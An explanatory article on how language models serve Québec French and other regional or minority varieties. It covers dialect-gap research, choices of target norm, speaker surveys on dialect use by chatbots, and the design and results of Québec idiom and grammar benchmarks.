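# Aligning language models with minority language communities inside dominant-language markets

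## Which communities are meant, and why models serve them differently

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Most of that text comes from a few large populations. Many other communities speak a regional form of a large language, or a small language of their own, in a market where a neighbouring population supplies most of the writing, customers and money. Aligning a model with such a community means fitting it to how people there write, the facts and institutions they live with, and their idea of a good answer. French-speaking Québec is one of the better-studied cases.

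Suppose a user in Montréal tells a chatbot that her employer will announce layoffs in the morning, and ends her message with "attache ta tuque avec de la broche". The phrase literally means "fasten your toque (a knitted winter hat) with wire", but she means "brace yourself". Someone in France would say "attache ta ceinture" ("buckle your seatbelt") and would ordinarily take *broche* to mean a brooch or a roasting spit. A model that misses the meaning may offer her advice about hats when she is worried about her job. *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) includes the phrase among 4,633 Québec expressions collected for testing models.

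### Three situations

Québec French is a *regional variety*, a form of a language used in one region, with its own words, idioms and conventions. The *prestige variety* is the form that schools and publishers treat as standard and that makes up most of the written record. For French, this is the French of France. Bavarian is related to standard German in a similar way. A model that handles a regional variety badly can still answer in the prestige variety, which the user will understand, so the problem isn't visible from outside. Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, argue that earlier surveys, which looked only at whole languages, probably overestimated how many speakers language technology serves.

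Basque, Catalan, Welsh and Māori are *minority languages*, separate languages whose speakers live where another language dominates. Basque has no near-identical standard that a model could use instead, so a model that is weak in Basque visibly produces broken grammar or replies in Spanish. But text in a separate language is easier to find because the language has its own name and its own Wikipedia, whereas a web page from Trois-Rivières is usually just labelled "French". *Low-Resource Dialect Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Khan, Saidani and colleagues, 2025) reports a training set of 86.57 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Québec French. It lists 445 million for a comparable Catalan project and 4.2 billion for a Basque one, although Basque has far fewer speakers than Québec French. These are the amounts that particular teams collected on different budgets, not the amounts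 that exist, but clearly the number of speakers does not determine how much text a developer can obtain.

Other speakers live among the majority and use a form of its language that the majority looks down on, called a *stigmatised variety*. African American English is the best-known example, and Dutch urban youth speech is another. Schools correct such speech, and few institutions promote it. Its speakers often also speak the standard variety, and Kantharuban and colleagues describe speakers of African American and Scottish English who have to mask their natural speech to get speech, dialogue and translation systems to work. Besides misunderstanding these speakers, a model may interpret their words correctly but still rate them less favourably because of how they write.

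### Québec's two larger neighbours

Québec's French speakers are outnumbered both by French speakers in France and by English speakers in North America. Université Laval's *La planète sous l'œil du Francoscope* (2020) gives 63 million French speakers in France and 8 million in Québec. Statistics Canada's *While English and French are still the main languages spoken in Canada* (2022) reports that, in the 2021 census, English was the first official language of 27.6 million Canadians and French that of 7.8 million. About 6.5 million people in Québec speak mainly French at home.

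The imbalance is greater over a wider area. *La Langue française dans le monde* (2026), a survey by the OIF, the intergovernmental organisation of French-speaking countries, reports 136.8 million French speakers in Western Europe and 13.8 million in the Americas, excluding the Caribbean, which it counts separately. French speakers make up about 1.4% of that region's 1.01 billion people. French accounts for roughly 3.5% of web content and English for about 20%.

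Most of the French text that models learn from is worded as in France, and much of their other text is about the United States. A Québec resident who asks in French about income tax needs an answer that covers two returns, one federal and one provincial. But most French-language writing on tax describes the French system, and most North American writing on it is in English and describes the American one. For French in general, OIF reports a strong cultural bias towards an American-centred view of the world and a fear that models built this way cannot handle or produce all the varieties of French.

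Speaker numbers are only a rough stand-in for this kind of weight. A newer OIF method, which includes schoolchildren from the age of six, yields 67.8 million French speakers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, about as many as in France, and nobody treats the French of Kinshasa as the standard. OIF recalls a distinction that the linguist Michel Francard drew in 1993 between "central" French-speaking communities, in France and Belgium, and "peripheral" ones such as those of Africa, the Caribbean and Louisiana. Political, economic and symbolic power decides who is central, and the norms of the centre can leave speakers elsewhere unsure of their own usage. (Québec complicates the picture by having official norms of its own, which differ from everyday speech.)

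### How a chat model is made, and where the larger group gains

Developers build a chat model in stages, and the larger group has an advantage at each of them.

*Pre-training* comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to make the token that followed a little more probable. Over trillions of tokens, common patterns come to influence predictions the most. If *broche* means a brooch fifty times for every time it means wire, a model with no other clue will favor the brooch sense. But predictions depend on the whole passage, which usually provides other clues, and a message full of Québec words can make the wire sense more probable. The model can therefore handle a minority usage if its training text contains enough examples to learn the surrounding context. Getting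 enough examples is difficult. Khan and colleagues note that most widely used models train predominantly on English, and that developers who add other languages take the text from the prestige variety.

Smaller groups do get some benefit from what models learn in related languages and varieties. OIF points out that French benefits from English because the two share a script, much vocabulary and many features of syntax. Québec French should gain even more from the French of France, but this also makes a model favour the wording of France wherever the two varieties differ.

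In *instruction tuning*, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text. These examples are few compared with the pre-training text, but they set how the model usually responds. Translating English examples by machine is much cheaper than writing new ones. According to Beauchemin and colleagues, the makers of two models specialised in French, Chocolatine and French-Alpaca, trained them on English texts machine-translated into the prestige variety, while the makers of a third, Lucie, used a dataset collected in France. The tuning that specialises a model in French may therefore have included no Québec text. Translated examples also keep their original subject matter, so a question about American health insurance is still about the American system after it is translated into French.

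The next stage is training on *preference data*, records of which of two or more answers people judged better. Commonly, a separate program learns to predict those judgments and scores the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judgments all go into one pool. For example, a hundred French-speaking raters, ninety-five of them in France, might choose between an answer with *week-end* and the same answer with Québec's *fin de semaine*. If most slightly prefer the wording they grew up with, the pool favours *week-end*, and the record does not show that the reason was geography. A model can therefore learn to avoid a usage it had already learned in pre-training. Outsiders have difficulty telling how far this happens in commercial systems, because the developers do not publish the training data.

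### Four questions under one word

"Aligned with the community" can mean at least four things, and a model may do well on one and badly on the next.

For the woman in Montréal, a model that understands the variety will recognize the expression about the wire and the hat as a warning.

A model can recognise an expression from a regional variety more easily than it can use it in the right place. Beauchemin and colleagues give the example of "lâcher son fou", to let loose and have fun, which suits a Friday night among friends but not a formal business meeting. Whether Québec's swear words are appropriate, many of them taken from church vocabulary, depends even more on the company. A model that can define them all might still produce a caricature of a Quebecer. Some users who write in Québec French will also want standard French back, for example in a cover letter.

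When a user writing in French has not said where she lives, a model may handle her idiom correctly but default to French labour law when explaining redundancy procedure, even if she lives elsewhere. A similar problem arises in Dutch. *Les chatbots parlent-ils vraiment néerlandais ?* (Ledoux-Beaugrand, 2026) reports that ChatGPT and similar tools have a good command of the language but do not always grasp its cultural context well, and that Flanders and the Netherlands are therefore working together on local alternatives.

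A model might treat a speaker as less educated, or give her a less thorough answer, than it would someone who wrote the same thing in the French of France. OIF holds that uneven training data leads to unequal treatment of people whose French is non-standard because of their social or ethnic origin. Improving the model's understanding of a variety does not fix this and could conceivably make it worse, since a model has to recognise a variety before it can discriminate against its speakers.

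### The dialect gap

The term *dialect gap* for the difference between a model's performance on the prestige variety and on a regional variety of the same language goes back to Kantharuban and colleagues. *DIALECTBENCH* (2024), a collection of tests for dialects and closely related languages, contains a formula for it:

gap = (score on the standard variety − score on the regional variety) / score on the standard variety

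A model that scores 80 on the standard variety and 60 on the regional one has a gap of 0.25, which is the 20-point drop divided by the standard score. If the scores are 40 and 20, the drop is still 20 points, but the gap is 0.5.

Kantharuban and colleagues tested six model versions on each of two tasks, machine translation to and from English (30 dialects of seven languages) and speech recognition (33 dialects, also of seven languages). They then looked for facts about a dialect or its speakers that correlated with better performance. The correlations are on a scale from −1 to 1, and an asterisk marks those with p below 0.05. The last column shows correlations with errors, so a *negative* number there means better service.

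| Kantharuban and colleagues | Translation into the dialect | Translation out of the dialect | Speech recognition errors, multilingual systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of vocabulary to the best-served variety | 0.48* | 0.69* | −0.70* |
| Gross domestic product (GDP) | 0.11 | 0.16 | −0.25 |
| GDP per person | 0.16 | 0.31* | 0.44* |
| Population size | 0.04 | −0.13 | −0.30 |

A dialect's closeness to the well-served variety is by far the strongest predictor of how well the systems handle it. The proposed explanation is that the systems were trained on little or no text in any dialect, so they handled a dialect well to the extent that it happened to resemble their training text.

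The evidence on wealth is much weaker than it was later made out to be. Beauchemin and colleagues summarise the study as showing that dialects of populations with higher GDP generally do better. The correlations with GDP all lean that way, but none is statistically significant. Higher GDP per person goes with somewhat better translation out of the dialect but more errors in speech recognition. Some of these figures exist only for whole countries, so the comparison leaves out minority groups within a country, such as speakers of Kven Finnish, who are the people one would most want to know about.

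The amount of training data also matters, but more data doesn't always narrow the gaps between varieties. Stronger translation systems, which had more training data, often showed larger gaps. The Mandarin dialects scored about equally on two weaker systems, but their scores diverged on a Google system that handled Mandarin better overall. Extra text in the standard variety raises the standard score first. Text in the dialect can close the gap, and sometimes a small amount is enough, but the results varied with the system and the direction of translation. Training one system on Low German improved its translations into English but left its translations into Low German poor. Gaps were generally larger when translating into the dialect than from it, which is some of the best early evidence for treating understanding and writing as separate abilities.

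These were translation and speech systems from 2023 or earlier. Researchers have since found the gap in chat models too. Beauchemin and colleagues tested 111 language models, and about 66% did significantly worse on Québec expressions than on those of France.

### Community size and grammatical complexity

*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do worse in some languages because the grammar is harder. The study asked six models and 40 native speakers of each of four languages for the plurals of 30 invented words per language, which no model can have memorised. In one English item, a "sottle" appeared in the garden yesterday and there was another one today, and the respondent has to say what there are two of now.

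Each language had a complexity score, computed from a database of grammatical features, and a number of speakers, which stood in for the unknown amount of training text. One of the six models, BERT, failed almost everything and was left out of the main analysis. The others did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. Both factors had an effect, but the statistical model based on number of speakers fitted the results better than the one based on complexity, with Akaike scores of 277.9 and 290.7 respectively (lower is better).

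The comparison is closer than it looks from those two numbers. The two theories predict the same ranking except that they swap Greek and Catalan, and the difference between the models' results in those languages fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Comparing Spanish with Catalan gives stronger evidence. Their complexity scores are nearly identical, 0.413 and 0.421, and the human speakers of the two languages did not differ significantly. Yet the models were much less accurate in Catalan, which has about 8 million speakers, than in Spanish, which has about 488 million. Still, with only four languages, anything else that separates English and Spanish from Greek and Catalan would fit the results about as well. The models were also free versions that newer ones have since replaced.

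Community size thus predicts accuracy across separate languages, whereas Kantharuban and colleagues found that it barely predicted translation accuracy among varieties of one language. The two results are compatible if accuracy depends on how much text in a language or dialect the model has learned from. A larger language supplies more text, but a larger dialect does not if developers collect only the standard variety. The model's accuracy on such a dialect then depends on how much the dialect shares with the standard. Québec French shares a great deal, so a model can get most Québec sentences right and still fail on the expressions that people in France do not use.

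## Deciding whose usage counts as correct

Before fitting a model to Québec French, a developer has to decide which Québec French to aim for. This determines which texts go into training, which replies raters should prefer and which test answers count as wrong. A developer can also make this choice without noticing. When Beauchemin and colleagues cleaned their list of 171 Québec words for testing models, they removed the anglicisms (borrowings from English). A model can therefore get a perfect score on that list even if it can't interpret any of the anglicisms that people in Québec use every day.

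### Three possible targets

In Québec, a public body called the Office québécois de la langue française (OQLF) gives official guidance on correct French. It oversees the Charter of the French Language, a 1977 law, and the Gouvernement du Québec gives it the job of running the province's policy on official terms. Under the Charter, it can either recommend a term or standardise one (OQLF, 2004). It also runs a free advice site, the Banque de dépannage linguistique, whose 2,667 articles show correct sentences in green and faulty ones in red. Such advice is a *prescriptive norm*, meaning that it records what an official body recommends, which may differ from what most people say.

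The Office's norm differs from France's. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a study of a small French-only model, points out that the Office coined and prefers *courriel* for "email", while people in France accept *e-mail*.

A second candidate is educated written usage, the French that Québec's newspapers, universities and publishers print. It overlaps heavily with the official norm, but no institution lists its contents, so a developer has to infer them from edited text. Outsiders forget this candidate most often. The instructions in *QFrBLiMa* (2026), a test of Québec French, tell models not to assume that Québec French means slang or *joual* (a traditional name for working-class Québec speech), because it can also be technical, institutional or formal. *La diversité de la normalisation/standardisation* describes French as having several centres of very unequal size. On that view, Québec can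 have its own standard.

The remaining candidate is everyday speech, including its anglicisms and religious swear words.

### One message, three versions

Suppose the woman in Montréal whose employer is announcing layoffs asks a chatbot to draft a note to a colleague. She wants to tell him to check his email, say that the numbers don't match what the boss told them, and add that this is no fun.

| Target | Draft |
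|---|---|
| OQLF recommendations | Bonjour, vérifie tes courriels. Les chiffres ne correspondent pas à ce que le patron nous a dit. Ce n'est pas amusant. |
| Educated written usage | Bon matin, regarde tes courriels. Les chiffres ne correspondent pas à ce que le patron nous a dit. C'est vraiment décourageant. |
| Everyday speech | Heille, checke tes courriels. Les chiffres matchent pas avec ce que le boss nous a dit. C'est pas le fun, câlisse. |

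The top draft follows the word pairs in *Right Tool, Right Job*, which gives *vérifier* as the normative choice over *checker*, *correspondre* over *matcher*, and *plaisir* or *amusant* over *fun*. Every word is correct, but the last sentence is wrong because "c'est pas le fun" here means roughly "this is rotten", whereas "ce n'est pas amusant" means that losing one's job is not entertaining. No adviser at the Office would write that, but a model might if its training rewarded it for replacing listed words with their listed equivalents.

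The draft also contains almost nothing from Québec, since a careful writer in Paris could have written all of it except *courriels*. According to Beauchemin and Khoury (2025), who collected sentences from the advice site in *QFrCoLA*, the grammar that the Office accepts is close to that of other French-speaking communities such as Belgium and Switzerland. Penalising anglicisms doesn't bring the model closer to Québec usage either, since people in France use *checker* freely in casual conversation. So a developer who rewards the official norm is mostly rewarding careful French in general, and the resulting model can follow the norm faithfully and still sound stiff and impersonal to a colleague.

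The middle draft would be acceptable in most Montréal offices. A purist would strike out *bon matin* as a copy of "good morning", though plenty of people open a work email with it. A developer who aims for educated usage has to decide hundreds of cases like this, and those decisions will favour people who already write like journalists.

The bottom draft suits a close colleague but not the employer. *Câlisse* comes from the word for a chalice. Using everyday speech as the target rewards a model for using the words people use but does not teach it when to use them. Formal text can also be a better source of Québec wording than casual text. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), models trained only on formal Québec text beat those trained only on informal text by an average of 5.3 points on Québec idioms.

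Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of how closely speakers' judgments match the official norm. In *QFrBLiMP*, they took pairs of sentences from the Office's advice site, one correct and one faulty, and asked twelve Québec students to pick the grammatical one. The majority agreed with the Office in 73% to 99% of pairs, depending on the type of grammar. However, the students had received feedback on practice items, and they were asked which sentence was grammatical, not which one they would say. Someone who regularly says "c'est pas le fun" still knows that a teacher would correct it. *QFrBLiMP* concedes that anglicisms are largely a matter of style and register, and Beauchemin and Khoury describe their own examples as illustrating "linguistic norms rather than speakers' feelings".

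The official norm is still the right target for some uses. An OQLF spokesman told France-Amérique that the government can regulate French in public settings, such as signs, job postings and administrative letters, but not in private ones. A chatbot on a government website is one of those public settings. A general-purpose chatbot may draft a job posting and then a text message to a friend, and none of the three targets fits both.

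### Being understood and being answered

Developers could ask speakers what they want. The most useful survey is *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024), which covered 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages in autumn 2023. Of these, 71% thought a voice assistant that understands their dialect would be useful, but only 48% wanted one that answers in it. For chatbots, the figures were 52% and 34%. A majority (59%) opposed dialect spellcheckers, and some explained that they want their spelling to reflect exactly how people talk where they live, not an arbitrary standard version of the dialect.

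The respondents were volunteers, recruited partly through dialect societies, and most of the tools they rated did not exist yet. About a third were language activists, but excluding them barely changed the ranking of the tools. Region made more difference. In Switzerland, where dialect has high prestige, 87% of respondents wanted assistants that understand it. Speakers of Low German, which is officially recognized as a language, were keener than other German and Austrian respondents on chatbots that answer in it.

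Black Americans surveyed by Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) in *My LLM might Mimic AAE* also gave different answers for different settings. The 104 respondents considered seven situations, such as a customer-service bot, a personal assistant and autocomplete for text messages. For each, they chose whether the system should always use standard English, always use African American English (AAE), detect the user's variety, or offer a switch. Most answers were standard English or the switch. Standard English was the most popular choice for email, while automatic detection was more acceptable in text messages.

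Stated wishes can differ from behaviour, so Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, ran an experiment, expecting people to trust an assistant more if it used their own variety. The 498 AAE speakers watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. One simulated assistant suggested answers in AAE and another in standard English, and participants could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves. They accepted slightly more suggestions from the standard-English assistant, trusted it more and found it less frustrating, though these effects were small (0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations). When participants had to choose between the two, their preference for the standard-English assistant was larger (0.44). One participant said that the AAE version "sounds like a joke and not natural", while others called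 it fun and relatable.

AAE speakers may still want AAE from a machine in some situations. The assistant's AAE consisted of ten stock phrases that GPT-4 had translated from standard English, and the task was a factual quiz, where most people would not choose to hear it. A parallel group of 487 speakers of queer slang had no overall preference between their two assistants.

Across these studies, people seem more willing to have a machine write in their variety when the words count as their own than when they count as the machine's, though none of the studies tested this directly. In the German survey, 58% wanted dictation software that writes down their speech in dialect, nearly as many as the 61% who wanted it in standard German, but far fewer wanted a chatbot to reply in dialect. Black Americans' greater openness to automatic detection in text messages is consistent with this pattern, since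 autocomplete there continues the user's own message. If this is right, the woman in Montréal may want the everyday draft for her colleague and a plainer Québec French when the chatbot gives her advice.

Some speakers may not want language tools to use their variety. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026), on the German dialects of South Tyrol in northern Italy, expects speakers to use standard German with such tools because they consider themselves good enough at it. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), 42 multilingual students, mostly from Curaçao and Aruba, most often preferred Papiamentu/o with family and friends, Dutch at university and English with AI. Such preferences are hard to interpret, because people who have learned that a chatbot is best in English will choose English, and a developer who reads that choice as lack of demand has no reason to improve the chatbot in other languages.

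Two Québec surveys bear on the question only indirectly. A 2023 survey on online shopping by the Office québécois de la langue française found that 46% of customers prefer a company's site or app to be in both French and English, but this doesn't show which kind of French they prefer. Université Laval (2026) reports that more than half of Québec's internet users now use generative AI, and that 84% of those AI users use ChatGPT. Most of them therefore get the French that ChatGPT writes by default, which an American company chose.

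The complaints in *L'IA face à la diversité linguistique et culturelle* (2026), a briefing by the Québec research observatory Obvia, are about comprehension. Its examples are an autocorrect that changes "je suis tanné" ("I'm fed up") to "talentueux" ("talented") and a chatbot that misreads a request in Québec French. The German and AAE results on replies probably apply only partly to Québec, because answering in Bavarian means writing a variety that most people only speak, whereas answering in Québec French can mean just using words like *courriel* and *fin de semaine*, as Montréal newspapers do. Québec French speakers seem more likely to resist a draft in everyday Québec French than one in educated Québec French.

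### Caricature

The main objection to having models write a regional variety is that they exaggerate it. Sandoval and colleagues had 228 Black American annotators rate passages on a scale from −2 to 2 without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. For the presence of African American English features, the annotators gave real interview transcripts 0.18 and GPT-4o mini's continuations of the same interviews 1.18, so the model used the dialect more heavily than the people it was imitating. The annotators found most of the model text not mocking and much of it believable, but Llama 3's imitations of tweets scored 0.14 for mockery, against −0.79 for the real tweets.

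People also rate heavier dialect poorly in conversation. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), chatbots with the heaviest AAE got the worst ratings on every measure, especially inoffensiveness. The likely cause is respelling, where the model writes words as they supposedly sound. *DialectLLM* (2026) compared dialect replies written the way a user might talk with toned-down versions meant for an assistant. Across six English dialects, native speakers preferred the toned-down reply in 53% to 99% of pairs, and one complained of "grammar that the model should not use".

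A caricature of a dialect can also contain errors. The AI-written Bavarian that 76 speakers rated for *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian* (2026) included an invented dialect form and a sentence with only one dialect word. Speakers from Upper Bavaria, the author's own region, rated the text higher than those from Lower Bavaria did, so one speaker's approval does not show that a text is acceptable across the whole variety. In Québec, a model also risks sounding old-fashioned, because about 18% of the training text that Khan and colleagues collected comes from books published between 1800 and 1960.

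### Correction

A developer who avoids caricature by always answering in the standard faces the opposite objection, that the model is erasing the variety by correcting it. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (Chang, 2026) makes this argument about Hakka, a minority language in Taiwan. People switch to Mandarin if AI tools work badly in Hakka. Tools that work well but standardize local words and forms of address let people use Hakka in more places, but reduce the variety within it. Teachers and websites may then reuse the standardized text, and later models may train on it.

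Chang acknowledges offering no measurements for Hakka. The nearest evidence is a study Chang cites of more than 880,000 texts. When language models rewrote the texts, they kept the content but made the writing less varied and weakened clues to the writer's identity. Whether this changes how a community speaks is unknown. Schools, broadcasters and a government support Québec French, which is in much less danger than Hakka.

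Chang's principle is "mainstreaming without homogenization", which means widening the settings where people can use a language without forcing one form of it on them. Under this principle, standardisation is not harmful in itself. Shared conventions help with teaching and communication, and users often want them. But a chatbot should standardise a user's language only when asked. If the woman in Montréal pastes in her everyday draft and asks the chatbot to fix the typos, it should leave *matchent pas* alone. If she asks it to turn the same note into a formal complaint, it should change the phrase to *ne correspondent pas*. A developer can test for this by giving a model the same text with and without a request for standard French and counting the unrequested changes.

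### Matching the user, or asking

An obvious remedy for both problems is to have the model answer people roughly as they write, but current training works against this. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, sent models the same requests in standard English and in several other varieties, and measured how much the replies moved towards the user's variety. A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests did, and 0 means they don't differ at all. Training on preference data lowered OLMo-2-7B's score for British spelling from 0.171 to 0.058. Its score for AAE was only 0.022 before this training and close to zero afterwards. However, the model can still use AAE features when asked to reply in AAE, and it did so at 57% of the rate found in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default.

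The team then built training pairs to teach moderate matching of a user's dialect. For an AAE or Singlish (Singapore English) user, the preferred reply used about as much of the variety as the user had, while the rejected reply was either fully standard or overloaded with dialect. For a standard-English user, the preferred reply was the standard one. On a small model, this training raised the matching score by 0.173 on dialect features it had not covered, with no detectable increase in dialect for standard-English users. A simpler method, which always preferred dialect to standard for dialect users, gave Singlish users about 2.6 times as much Singlish as they had written. The moderate method reduced this to 0.8 times as much.

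It still failed three of the five criteria the team had set in advance. The most serious failure was that when users wrote "Please answer in Standard English", the model still used 0.68 dialect features per 100 words, while the comparison model used none. A system that ignores that request takes away the control that Black Americans in the survey asked for. The recipe had hardly any effect on a larger model.

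Even a perfect match to the user's style would sometimes be wrong. A user who swears about her boss, for example, is not asking the model to swear at her. Formality should depend on who will read the text, so the user's own style is a useful guide only when she is the reader.

Asking users which usage they want avoids guesswork, and the switch was among the most popular options in the survey by Sandoval and colleagues. Asking before every reply would annoy users, so in practice this means a setting that they can override in any message, with the choice between Québec and France separate from the choice between formal and casual. Most people never open the settings, though, so the developer still has to pick a default. For Québec, the evidence on replies favours educated written usage. The model would still fully understand everyday speech and use it on request, and it would use the Office's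 terms in official documents. That default relies heavily on studies of German and English speakers, and a survey showing the three drafts to people in Québec would be a cheap way to check it.

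## Testing whether a model understands the variety

Even if a chatbot replies in educated written French, it has to understand a woman in Montréal who writes the way she talks. A useful test focuses on what Québec French doesn't share with the French of France, and Beauchemin and colleagues chose idioms. They argue that a model trained only on the French of France can work out most of Québec's grammar from that data, but not that "fasten your hat with wire" means "brace yourself", because that meaning comes from the history and culture of the people who say it.

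### An idiom test and its control

QFrCoRE, the larger of the two Québec tests, contains 4,633 expressions. Its main sources are two printed dictionaries, one of Québec expressions (2009) and one of proverbs and sayings (2008), which the team scanned, converted to text and cleaned largely by hand. The smaller test, QFrCoRT, contains 171 single words, such as "Tiguidou!", which people say when something has gone extremely well.

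A model might fail on these simply because idioms are hard in any variety. The team therefore built a control, MFrCoE, with 4,938 expressions from France. These come from a book of the French public's 1,001 favourite expressions and from Expressio, a website about idioms. If a model does well on MFrCoE and badly on QFrCoRE, a general weakness with idioms can't explain the low QFrCoRE score.

Each question shows the model an expression and ten definitions, one of which is right. To get nine wrong ones, the team gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the expression and its true definition and asked for another that was "believable, but wrong". Sometimes the machine paraphrases the true definition instead, which would give the question two right answers. So a program scored each wrong definition for similarity to the true one:

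similarity = 0.470 × BERTScore + 0.176 × ROUGE + 0.353 × BLEU

BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words, while ROUGE and BLEU count the words and phrases two texts share. If the total exceeded 0.45, the program discarded the definition and had a stronger model, GPT-4.1, write a new one, with more randomness at each further attempt.

For an expression that means "to be furious", GPT-4o-mini proposed "to be seized with great anger or fury" as a wrong definition. Its BERTScore was 0.79, its ROUGE 0.47 and its BLEU zero, for a combined score of about 0.456, so the program rejected it as too similar to the correct definition. The program kept another proposal, about cooking a dish of boar meat, which scored 0.36. (The boar probably comes from the expression itself, since Quebecers call an angry person "en beau verrat", and a *verrat* is a boar.) The boar definition is a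 good wrong answer because a model that knows the word but not the idiom might choose it. But the rejected paraphrase was barely over the limit, and one that shared fewer words with the correct definition would probably have passed. The team set the limit by trial and error and checked the remaining definitions by hand.

The program then put the true definition in a random position. The prompt asks in French what the Québec expression means (or, for MFrCoE, the French expression) and instructs the model to answer only with the number of the right definition, counting from zero. A model that picks the right definition but counts from one therefore gets the question wrong.

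### What 111 models scored

Of the 111 models, 73 did significantly better on the expressions from France, 10 on those from Québec, and 28 showed no significant difference. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. Anyone can download and run an *open* model, while a *proprietary* one is available only through the company that owns it.

| Model | QFrCoRE (Québec) | MFrCoE (France) |
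|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (proprietary) | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.1 (proprietary) | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview (proprietary) | 80.7 | 99.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| GLM-4.5 (open) | 83.0 | 96.2 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base (open) | 57.4 | 84.7 |
| Chocolatine-2-14B (open, tuned on French) | 11.3 | 72.1 |
| Random guessing | 9.9 | 10.4 |

The study decides what is significant with a two-proportion z-test, which compares the difference between two scores with the difference that chance alone would usually produce:

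z = (p_F − p_Q) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n_F + 1/n_Q) ]

Here p_F and p_Q are the shares of correct answers on the France and Québec sets, n_F and n_Q are the numbers of questions in those sets, and p is the share correct on both sets combined. A positive z means the model scored higher on the France set. The study counts a difference as significant if z is above 3.29 or below −3.29, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand comparisons.

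Take Qwen3-235B-thinking, an open model that scored 64.00% on Québec expressions and 55.67% on French ones.

- The combined share is p = (0.5567 × 4,938 + 0.6400 × 4,633) / 9,571 = 0.597.
- The bottom of the fraction is √(0.597 × 0.403 × 0.000418) = 0.01003.
- So z = (0.5567 − 0.6400) / 0.01003 = −8.3, far past the threshold.

The thinking version of Qwen3-235B is the only one of the ten models favouring Québec that did reasonably well. Almost all the others scored under 20% on Québec expressions (QFrCoRE) and even lower on French ones (MFrCoE). Its result is still strange, because the version without extended reasoning got 75.7% on Québec expressions and 91.9% on French ones. The thinking version was worse at both, and its score dropped more on the French expressions, so something probably went wrong with its answers. The z-test can't detect such a problem, because it shows only that the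 difference between a model's Québec and French scores is too large to be luck.

With this many questions, even a small gap can be statistically significant. A difference of about 3.4 points is enough in the middle of the scale, and about 2 points is enough near 90%. The number of models with a significant gap, 73, therefore doesn't measure the size of the problem. Those models include both Chocolatine-2, which scores 61 points lower on Québec expressions than on French ones, and Claude Opus 4.1, which scores under 4 points lower. Still, even Claude's gap is large when counted in mistakes, with about 214 Québec expressions wrong against 49 French ones.

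### Proprietary, open and French-tuned models

Proprietary models averaged 83% on QFrCoRE and 91% on QFrCoRT. Open models averaged 35% and 40%, excluding the weakest group, whose models were all open. Beauchemin and colleagues conclude that Quebecers who want a model to understand them have to pay a company and send it their data, which rules out uses such as medical records. To get good results from an open model, they would have to abandon their own variety for the French of France, which the study calls "a form of AI colonization".

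The results support the milder conclusion that small open models do worse on QFrCoRE than some larger ones. The team's own machines could only run models of up to about 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so most of the open models it tested were small, and none of these scored above 58%. The team used outside services to test some much larger open models, and Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek's models all scored above 80%. A hospital with powerful enough computers could run one of these and keep its records in the building, but someone with only a laptop could not.

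The study attributes the proprietary models' lead more to training data than to size, because size predicted scores only weakly. For instance, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters outscored two OLMo models with 32 billion each. Outsiders can't check this explanation because the companies don't publish their training data. Also, none of the top-scoring models is known to be small.

Tuning a model on French didn't help. None of the French-specialised models reached the top group, and the best of them on QFrCoRE, French-Alpaca, got 23.7%. These models are also small, so it is fairer to compare them with general models of similar size. Chocolatine-2 and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B both have nearly 15 billion parameters, but Chocolatine-2 scored far higher on expressions from France (72.1% against 49.0%) and far lower on those from Québec (11.3% against 34.8%). This is only one pair of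 models, and their training differed in other ways, but the result fits the concern that tuning on text in the prestige variety makes a model worse at other varieties. The low scores of Lucie and CroissantLLM are weak evidence about dialect, because both models were also close to guessing on the French of France.

### Grammar

The same research group built two tests of grammar. The 1,761 sentence pairs in QFrBLiMP come from the OQLF's advice site and cover 20 points of grammar. The model doesn't have to answer anything. A program measures how well the model predicts each sentence, and the model passes if it predicts the correct one better. The measure is *perplexity*, which is lower for text that the model finds more predictable:

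perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ log P(token given the tokens before it) ]

where n is the number of tokens. Suppose the two sentences are "Sa maison est neuve" ("His house is new") and "Sa maison est neuf", which wrongly uses the masculine adjective. A model might give the first three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, then give *neuve* 0.04 and *neuf* 0.01. The perplexities are 7.1 and 10, so the model passes.

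This method needs the model's internal probabilities, so Beauchemin and colleagues could test only open models. They tested 77, and the larger ones mostly scored between 85% and 90%, just below the majority judgment of the twelve Québec students. On verb endings in *-é* and *-er*, which sound the same and which French speakers often confuse in writing, many models passed every pair, while the students scored 93%. The hardest category was "orphaned prepositions", which have no noun after them, as in "la fille que je sors avec" ("the girl I'm going out with"). The students scored 84% on these, the largest Qwen model 60% and the smallest Bloom model 21%.

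The study attributes these failures to rare, abstract rules that models struggle to learn. But guessing would give about 50%, so a model that scores 21% regularly picks the sentence that the Office marks as wrong. It may have learned how people write informally, or the faulty sentences may contain more predictable words. The students also disagreed with one another most in this category. A low score here matters little if a developer wants a model to understand everyday speech.

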